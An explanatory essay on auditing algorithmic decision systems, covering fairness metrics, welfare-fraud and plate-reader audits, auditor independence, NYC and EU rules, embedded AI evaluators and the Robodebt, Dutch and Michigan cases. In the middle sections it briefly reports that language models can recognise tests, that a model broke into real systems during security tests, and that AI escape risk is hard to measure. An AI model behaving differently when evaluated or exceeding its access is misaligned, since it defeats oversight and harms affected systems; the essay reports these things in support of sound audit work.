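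Northpointe replied that a high score meant about the same for both groups. Of the people COMPAS had rated as higher risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) says ProPublica's audit revealed systemic racial bias, but both sets of figures are correct, and that conclusion depends on preferring ProPublica's measure to Northpointe's.

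They can both be correct because the groups had different base rates. By ProPublica's count, about 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, soon proved that when base rates differ, an imperfect score cannot be equal by every such measure. An example with benefit claims shows why:

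| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent | 500 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Share of honest claimants flagged | 200 of 500, or 40% | 80 of 800, or 10% |

The software finds the same share of frauds in each group, and a flag is equally reliable in each. Yet an honest person in group A is four times as likely to face an investigation. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *P* for precision, the share of honest people flagged is

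*f* = *r* × *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *P*) / *P*.

If *r* and *P* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, *f* must also differ, unless the software makes no wrongful flags or catches nobody. The agency could make *f* equal by flagging 240 more honest people in group B, but that would lower precision in group B to 27% and help nobody in group A.

An auditor should therefore decide beforehand which measure of error matters most, and still publish the others. When a flag itself stops someone's income, the share of honest people flagged should take priority because they are wrongly harmed. When a flag leads to an offer of extra help, recall (the share of people needing help who are flagged) may matter more, since the main harm is to those the software misses.

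Auditors also need to check the base rates. ProPublica counted someone as reoffending if police records showed a new offence, so people whom police watch more closely will appear to reoffend more often. This can make a score look equally precise across groups even when the people it flags in each group reoffend at different rates. In the benefits case, the random sample of unflagged claims avoids this problem because the auditor investigates people whom the agency had no reason to suspect.

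### Amsterdam's pilot

Amsterdam tried hard to avoid these failures when it built Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes what happened. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits, and left out nationality and gender. In tests on past cases, it still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others. The gap largely disappeared after the developers gave some of the past cases more weight and others less, and retrained the model.

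From April to July 2023, the city tried the revised model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also didn't improve on the caseworkers as the city had hoped it would, and the city abandoned it that November.

The tests on past cases did not predict this, possibly because past investigations were not a random sample of applicants and because new applicants differed from old ones. Testing beforehand is still worthwhile because it exposed the first bias before the model affected anyone, but only results from real applications could show the second bias.

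A pilot of this size cannot rule out smaller biases. Suppose it had flagged 80 women and 80 men, and that 40 of the women and 32 of the men were flagged wrongly. The gap would be ten percentage points, with a range from −5 to 25, which is consistent with no bias or with a serious one. A city can plan for this by calculating how many applications it needs to detect the smallest gap it would act on. It should also measure caseworkers' errors in the same way, because dropping a biased model helps applicants only if caseworkers treat them better.

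### Auditing the people who search

Plate readers also store past sightings, which officers can search to find out where a car has been. An officer can misuse these records to follow a former partner even if the system is working perfectly. Detecting this misuse requires an audit of the users, which needs different records and can find different errors from an audit of the machine.

Atlanta carried out a large audit in 2026, after dozens of Georgia officers had lost their jobs or faced arrest in the preceding months over alleged misuse of Flock's license plate reader system. The mayor ordered the police and the city's law department to conduct it, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). They looked for employees who had used the system for personal reasons (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Atlanta police auditing use of Flock license plate reader system*). *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable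 searches by Atlanta police officers* (Abusaid, 2026) reports that they flagged roughly 79 of 115,578 searches, or 0.07%, for further investigation. The police chief expected the investigation to take up to 60 days, and the department began monthly audits.

The 0.07% is the share of searches that were flagged, which may differ from the rate of misuse. As the city pointed out, some of the 79 flagged searches may have been proper, and there may also be improper searches among the other 115,499. If an officer enters a plausible case number before looking up a neighbour, the search looks ordinary. An auditor could draw 500 of the unflagged searches at random and check that each case exists, that the officer worked on it and that the plate was connected to it. Even if all 500 were proper, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound on misuse of 0.6% of all unflagged searches, or about 690 searches.

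That check is possible only if officers record their reasons. In Austin, at times one search in five had no clearly documented reason, according to The Austin Chronicle. Both of the LAPD's search programs, Flock's and Motorola's, prompt for case details and a reason, but officers can type almost anything as the case details. The inspector general found that this made misuse much harder to detect. The department inspected search terms every month but did not formally document the results, and its audit division had produced one report on access, in 2022.

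Outside agencies may also search the data, and a review limited to a city's own officers would miss those searches. *Feds 'improperly' accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds* (Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros, 2026) reports that San Francisco's police found 299 improper searches of their plate data by federal and out-of-state agencies over a year.

None of these reviews tested how often the cameras misread a plate or how many innocent drivers police stopped. Roseville's internal affairs unit audits accounts, searches and manually added plates every 60 days, but its list of tasks does not include the accuracy of alerts. A city that announces a clean audit should say whether it checked how officers used the system or how accurate the alerts were, and who chose the cases. In McDonough, Georgia, Flock's own auditing tool picked out 32 searches from the first seven months of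 2026, and the police department reviewed its own officers and cleared all 32, WSB-TV reports.

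## Giving outside auditors access and independence

When a police department clears its own officers, as McDonough's did, residents must rely on the department's own account. An outside auditor's findings are more credible, provided the auditor had enough access to find a problem and the department could not stop them from reporting it.

### What an auditor can see

Suppose an employer uses software to score job applications, and an auditor wants to know whether women lose out.

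| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's published figures | Whether the sums are right and the figures agree with one another | Whether the figures are true |
| Permission to submit test applications | Whether changing only the applicant's sex changes the score | What happened to real applicants |
| Decision records | How many men and women applied, passed and got interviews | Why the results differ |
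| The model, its training data and the staff | Which data or design choice caused the difference | Anything that nobody recorded or remembers |

Test applications can miss a lot of bias. Suppose the software deducts points for a gap in employment, which more women than men have. Two applications that differ only in sex will contain the same gap and get the same score, so the software will pass the test. But the decision records would show that fewer women reach an interview. To find out why, the auditor may need the training data, which could reveal that the developer copied the pattern from an employer's past hires.

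*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the limits of black-box access, which lets auditors test a model only by querying it. At the time, outside audits of the leading AI models mostly relied on this kind of access. White-box access also lets auditors see a model's internal numbers and retrain it. Outside-the-box access gives them documents, source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

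An auditor with black-box access can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Suppose a hiring model rejects every application that contains a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in one application in a million. An auditor who sent 10,000 random applications would have a 1% chance of including the phrase, and would need to send about three million for a 95% chance. An auditor with white-box access can find such a phrase much more easily by calculating which changes to an application would lower its score most.

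Queries also pass through any filters around the model, so the auditor cannot tell whether the model is sound or a filter is hiding its mistakes. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Even with white-box access to the whole model, an auditor who has no documents cannot evaluate how the developer chose its data and methods, according to the comparison by Casper and colleagues.

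*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because queries provide concrete evidence about the actual system, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk than deeper access. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor tests the version and settings in real use, and if the system behaves the same way during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, without seeing the software.

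Language models can sometimes recognise tests too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one of three reasons why checking a finished model shortly before release is not enough. The other two are that companies may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that safety depends on procedures such as monitoring every use of the model.

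For most decisions about people, however, access to decision records matters more than access to the model's internals. An auditor in Los Angeles could have studied the license plate readers' software for months without learning that 161 alerts came from outdated entries on a list of stolen cars.

### Who chooses, pays, dismisses and censors

A company that chooses its own auditor can distort the result even if nobody lies. Suppose a system's true error rate is 10%, and five honest auditors would each estimate it with a typical error of two percentage points. If the company can predict which auditor will be most lenient and hires that one, the published estimate will average about 7.7%.

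Payment creates a different problem, because an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to please the client. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and re-measured a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without re-measurement.

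If a company can dismiss auditors or cut off their access, they may soften their reports. A fixed term helps, as does a duty to publish the reason for ending an audit early. Letting auditors at least say that the company removed something from a report makes censorship more visible. But a company that sets the scope of the audit may never need to censor the report. For example, an auditor who can examine only accuracy tests will not find out that nobody answers appeals.

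### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion in the city have needed a bias audit done within the past year. They must post a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not cover age or disability.

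The auditor must not have been involved in developing or using the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The share of covered employers that had posted an audit could be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 used tools covered by the law, to 100%, if only those 18 did. The investigators could not tell where in this range the true figure lay, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Finding no audit therefore does not prove a violation, which is the problem the study's title refers to.

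The city's rules make it easy for an employer to decide it is exempt. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer whose recruiters supposedly weigh a score and a CV equally therefore has no duty to publish anything. Colorado's adopted rules are stricter, because they presume that if the employer looked at a score, the score influenced the decision.

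This discretion also makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above the usual threshold of 0.8. The software may be fair, or employers with bad results may have chosen not to publish them. Suppose 100 employers have audits done, and 70 get ratios above 0.8. If 35 of those 70 publish their results but only three of the other 30 do, 92% of the published audits will show ratios above 0.8.

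The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, might have settled some of these questions by asking employers directly. But the New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that its enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the department had found one, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. Some of the 17 may not be violations, since the Comptroller's staff had the same difficulty judging who is covered.

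Timko and Schmidt describe inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records and little proactive enforcement in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Relying on complaints was bound to work badly, because applicants rarely know that software scored them. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations.

As long as employers can privately decide that they are exempt, better enforcement will not let the public tell whether an employer that has not published an audit is breaking the rules. The city could require every employer above a certain size to file one of three statements each year: that it uses no such tool, that it uses one and has published the audit, or that it uses one it considers exempt, with reasons. An employer that filed nothing would be breaking the rules, and the department could check a random sample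 of the claimed exemptions.

### Audits and data access under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids this problem for the largest online platforms. The European Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it is clear which companies must be audited. Each company must pay for an audit every year, give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, and publish the report, though it may remove confidential information.

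The companies still choose their auditors, but with limits. An auditor cannot have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months or have audited it for more than ten years in a row, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The first reports, published in late 2024, included adverse findings, so auditors do sometimes criticise the companies that pay them. But the audits mainly check whether a platform meets its legal duties, and a platform can have a proper complaints system and still remove many posts wrongly.

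The Act also lets researchers study questions that neither the platform nor its auditor chose. Platforms must give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. If a platform objects that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, it must propose another way to provide the data, and the regulator decides.

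Platforms have resisted even the simpler duty to share public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, developers assess their own high-risk systems in fields such as hiring, welfare and education. Verma and colleagues describe official outside assessors, called notified bodies, as evaluating these systems, but notified bodies have a role mainly in biometric systems and in products such as medical devices. The developer can usually choose which notified body to hire.

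### Public inspectors

A public inspector is more independent because the organisation it inspects does not hire or dismiss it. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can compel an organisation to undergo a data-protection audit. Its audits of five police forces that use facial recognition led to 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted or partially accepted all of them, according to Local Government Lawyer. A force that partially accepts a recommendation might do nearly all of it or almost nothing, so readers also need to know what each force declined to do.

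An approaching audit may prompt an organisation to look for problems itself. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police had paused its live facial recognition before the audit, after finding potential risks of inaccuracy and bias. But if a force pauses a system, inspectors cannot watch officers use it and have to rely on records and interviews.

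The ICO checks whether police forces handle personal data lawfully and fairly. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, found investigators treating face matches as evidence. Neither body works only on facial recognition. The independent watchdog the government promised in November 2026 could examine the whole process, from the accuracy of the software to what officers do after an alert. Its independence will depend on who appoints its head, who sets its budget, and whether it can demand records and publish findings without a minister's permission.

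### Inside the AI companies

No public inspector has comparable access to the companies that build the most advanced AI models, so outside scrutiny depends largely on terms the companies agree to. In September 2026 Anthropic promised "employee-like access" to outside evaluators. In October its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

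The terms on which outside auditors work with AI companies differ considerably. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, describes METR's terms at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of the agreements with OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
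|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team has | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
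| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Can the evaluator discuss the redactions? | Yes, including whether they were justified | Yes, if they affected its conclusions | Yes, including their effect on its conclusions |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's commitment. He compares Goodfire's part to contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR would have more freedom in its planned assessment at OpenAI because it would set its own priorities, though only within one large training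 run.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap, because outsiders have fewer other ways to learn about these models than about released ones. Transluce will test at least one internal-only model. If it found that the model deceived its users, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it could not tell the public.

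The rule about staff conversations is better justified, because an employee may speak carelessly or misremember. Apollo can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers would at least know about a refusal.

Evaluators have also disclosed smaller edits. METR (2025) reported that OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to an earlier draft of a paper, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. The edit didn't change METR's conclusions, but it removed some evidence of how OpenAI had responded to one of METR's recommendations.

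### Three METR reviews

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how access can change conclusions. The first review (METR, 2026), published in May, examined the risk that a model might automate research and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone, and agreed only because other evidence, including its own tests, had since shown that the model could not do such research in key fields.

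In an October review for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the claim that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

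They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. But they could not check from one report what Anthropic had left out, and they were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

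METR had extensive internal data for its November work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, and its deeper access gave it grounds to question Anthropic's own judgement on this.

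However, the public can check very little of the reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, far more than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR could say that evidence had been redacted and describe it in general terms, so readers know what they have to take on trust.

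Having to show records to an outsider can also expose mistakes. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found a fourth case in August, in transcripts the search had missed, while assembling files for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

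### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but bank examiners have legal powers and banks cannot remove them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, METR has too few staff, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees.

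These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. Its work still has value, since it has published criticism of Anthropic's evidence and could tell the public if Anthropic expelled it. But ties like these may affect which questions an evaluator thinks to ask, which a redaction notice wouldn't show.

Money is a clearer problem in Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, yet it will pay for Accenture's work. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture also already has the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better but does not yet exist. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*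 (2026), Anthropic also says there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. This removes one incentive to favor OpenAI, but free work is hard to sustain on a large scale. AI companies could instead pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and an independent board could assign the evaluators, much as the researchers did in Gujarat.

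Making auditors independent would not solve a problem that Cotra (2026) raises in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*: nobody has an established method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Financial auditors have settled rules to apply, but two excellent AI evaluators could look at the same evidence and disagree. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of the evidence, so that other scientists can develop better methods. For people who doubt the judgement of the evaluator METR, this would also help more than a second evaluator working under the same redactions.

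### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies have good reason to keep some material secret. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could run it without safeguards, and decision records contain private facts about applicants and patients. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to let auditors work without releasing such material. An auditor can test a model's internals through an interface that prevents copying, or work in a secure room on the company's premises, under a contract that penalises leaks.

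These measures protect the evidence during the audit, but someone must still decide what the public can read. The CJEU's solution for trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would suit AI audits too. If METR and Anthropic disagreed about a redaction, a regulator with security clearance could read the passage and rule on the redaction.

Cost is often a weaker objection to outside audits than it sounds. The benefits auditor in the earlier example examined 700 claims. Spending three hours on each at $60 an hour would cost $126,000, or $1.26 for each of the year's 100,000 claims. The auditor could wait to examine the model until the outcomes showed a problem that the auditor could not explain from the records. Small employers that use the same hiring software could share one audit of it, as long as each also published its own results.

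Some of the most useful auditors have no agreement with the organisation. An academic who sends fictional applications to a hiring site may break its terms of use. Researchers who wanted to test job sites for discrimination brought *Sandvig v. Barr*, in which a US federal court held in 2020 that breaking terms of use alone was not a crime under the main anti-hacking law. A company can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. Facebook shut the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021 while they were studying its political advertising.

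A company that welcomes scrutiny can promise in writing not to sue or ban researchers who follow reasonable rules. The rules would require them to use their own test accounts, collect no more personal data than they need, stop if they could harm someone, and report a dangerous flaw to the company first. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI likewise wants its assessors to allow time for fixes before they publish. That period should have a fixed limit, such as 90 days, because a company that could extend it indefinitely could block publication.

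## Acting on what is found

An auditor's report helps nobody until someone with authority acts on it. Once an organisation has confirmed an error, it should:

1. stop the system, or limit it to decisions the fault cannot affect;
2. find everyone the same fault has affected;
3. reverse those decisions without waiting for appeals;
4. compensate people for losses that a reversal does not repair;
5. report the fault to the people affected, to regulators and to others who use the same software;
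6. decide who should face consequences.

The first report should go out while the other steps are still under way.

### Stopping rules

Even an owner with the authority to stop a system can usually find a reason to wait for more evidence, so the organisation should fix the conditions in advance. An agency whose software cuts benefits might adopt these rules:

| Event | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
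| A weekly check of 100 random cuts finds four or more wrong | Stop automated cuts until staff know the cause |
| Someone loses their home because of a wrongful cut | Pause all cuts of that kind the same day |
| A tribunal rules that the method cannot justify a cut | Stop using the method on anyone unless a higher court overturns the ruling |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Return to the previous version or to manual decisions |

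The error limit in the first rule is a compromise between catching faults quickly and avoiding false alarms. If 1% of cuts are normally wrong, chance alone will trigger the rule in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If a fault raises the error rate to 5%, the rule has a 74% chance of catching it in the first week and a 93% chance within two. A limit of three errors would catch the fault in the first week 88% of the time, but would also stop a healthy system about four times a year.

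The agency also needs a rule for restarting the system. Someone other than the system's owner should confirm that staff have found the cause and tested the repair on new cases. The remedy has to address the cause. Los Angeles let a camera supplier's contract lapse, but that did not correct the outdated lists that caused its false alerts.

### Finding everyone with the same fault

Suppose a tenant wins her appeal because the software matched her to a stranger's payroll record. The agency should then search its decision records for every claim that the software matched by name despite different dates of birth. Say it finds 1,200, and the records prove the mistake in 900. The agency can restore those payments immediately and resume payments in the other 300 cases while staff check them.

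If the agency waited for appeals instead, and one person in eight appealed and won, 150 people would get their money back and 1,050 would not. If the agency pays first, some of the 300 may not be entitled to the money. If 30 are not, and each receives $1,100 before staff finish checking, the agency overpays by $33,000. Waiting until the checks are done would leave the other 270 without money they are owed in the meantime.

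The agency should pay into the accounts it has on file, because people who have moved may never see a letter inviting them to apply. It also has to call off debt collectors and correct any record it has passed to another agency.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia's government failed at nearly every one of these steps between 2015 and 2019 with its automated scheme to recover supposed overpayments of social security, popularly known as Robodebt. The scheme's central calculation was a division that anyone could do by hand, and no machine learning was involved. The government removed human checks, made recipients prove their innocence and ignored evidence that the results were wrong. Those failures could accompany any software, and the error would have been harder to find with a complex model.

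The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme explains the method in its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Software compared the income that employers reported to the tax office with the income that recipients declared. If the two differed, the recipient had to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, or confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer gave, often a whole year. But the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

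For example, a woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lose her job, and then receive $500 a fortnight in benefits for the other half. She correctly declares no income while on benefits. Under a simplified rule, a recipient can earn $150 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while on benefits | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
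| Reduction in benefit | $0 | ½ × ($1,000 − $150) = $425 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $75 |
| "Overpayment" over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,525 |

The scheme also added a 10% penalty, which would bring her false debt to about $6,078.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year and could ask employers for details. The new scheme was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three past years. The government's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the scheme went back about five years. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. In pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so averaging was bound to decide many cases. By late January 2017, the scheme had produced debts for 76% of the people who had gone through the online system.

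### Warnings from start to finish

The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for its policy. Both had early evidence against averaging. A summary of the commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes a 2014 analysis by Human Services in which just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand.

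| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Officials took averaging out of the wording of the proposal, and Cabinet approved it |
| December 2016 and January 2017 | News reports described false debts and a young man's suicide | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman asked whether averaging was legal | Officials gave a misleading account, then cited the Ombudsman's mild report as proof of legality |
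| During the scheme | Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The department corrected those cases and carried on |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on it in November |

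Peter Whiteford, a professor who warned about averaging in 2017, told ANU Reporter that he thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

The tribunal rulings gave the department its best chance to stop, because each one identified a fault that affected everybody. The department disagreed with them but did not appeal, although an appeal might have produced a ruling it had to follow. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients could not learn from them. When Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. An organisation can correct one decision to protect all the others from challenge.

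The scheme also shows why there needs to be a rule for restarting a paused system. The Australian Public Service Commission later found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, caused averaging to resume in August 2017 when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be inaccurate.

### Refunds and two settlements

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court writes that the government unlawfully claimed debts of at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

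In May 2020, after the Solicitor-General advised that it was bound to lose a class action, the government announced that it would refund every repayment of a debt based even partly on averaging, and cancel any balance still owed. People did not have to appeal. Some of them had been overpaid, but identifying them would have delayed everyone else's refund. Refunding everyone was the right way to correct a group of decisions, though it should have happened five years earlier.

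Refunds did not cover the harm the debts had caused. In 2021 the court approved a A$112 million settlement of the class action. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. In June 2026 Beach replaced the first settlement with one worth up to A$548.5 million more, of which A$475 million is for compensation.

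This time people had to register, and about 125,000 did, according to The New Daily (2026). Those who had repaid a false debt can take A$1,750 without further proof. Others can take A$1,000 if they show a loss, and people who suffered more can ask for an individual assessment. Relatives can also claim if they developed a psychiatric illness after a death to which a debt materially contributed. The last payments are due by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. One objector pointed out that many of the poorest victims would not realise they had to register, which the first settlement had not required. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

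The government had expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from the package of measures that included Robodebt. The New Daily puts the scheme's cost at more than A$2.4 billion.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. For automated decisions, it called for a clear route to review, published rules that independent experts could examine, and a public body to audit the systems. It also recommended that the agency identify tribunal cases that raise wider legal problems and bring them to senior officials' attention.

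### Who faced consequences

In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission reported that 12 people had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. They included Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon, but neither could face a penalty because both had left their posts as department heads. The commission recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for the four who still worked in the public service, and one of them retired before the penalty applied.

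The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and in March 2026 found serious corrupt conduct by two. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors. It thought the admissible evidence was too weak for a conviction, partly because criminal courts could not hear key admissions made during its investigation.

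It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had found that he failed to make an obvious inquiry and so allowed Cabinet to be misled. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* reports that Morrison welcomed the 2026 findings and blamed departmental officials.

### The Dutch and Michigan cases

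The Dutch tax authority demanded that parents repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, over small mistakes or unfounded suspicions of fraud. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose applications for checking, and the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The model was only part of the cause, because officials and courts also read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit if they could not account for a small part of it.

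Michigan's unemployment agency introduced software called MiDAS in October 2013. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over weeks in which they had not worked. It sent online questionnaires to people, many of whom had stopped checking their accounts, and treated silence as grounds for finding fraud. Penalties were up to four times the supposed overpayment. When the state reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings, it found no fraud in 93% of them.

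| | Australia | Netherlands | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wrongly pursued | About 433,000 | More than 40,000 parents | About 40,000 |
| Time to discovery | Legal warnings before launch; stopped after four years | Ombudsman's report in 2017 on families cut off in 2014; parliamentary inquiry in 2020 | Automated findings stopped after nearly two years |
| Repayment | Refunds from 2020; compensation until 2028 | At least €30,000 for each recognised victim, from 2021 | About $21 million refunded by 2017; $20 million settlement in 2022 |
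| Personal consequences | Code breaches and corruption findings, but no referral to prosecutors | Cabinet resigned in January 2021; prosecutors declined to investigate the tax authority | Agency director moved to another job in 2017 |

Michigan took the least time to stop, but its victims waited until July 2022 for the state's supreme court to confirm that they could sue for damages. The Dutch cabinet resigned, which looks like the most severe consequence, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and stayed in office. When a whole cabinet resigns, voters may find it hard to tell which minister did what.

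### Who can be made to pay

Governments paid most of the money in these cases. When a private company's software causes the harm, its developer and deployer may blame each other or the software.

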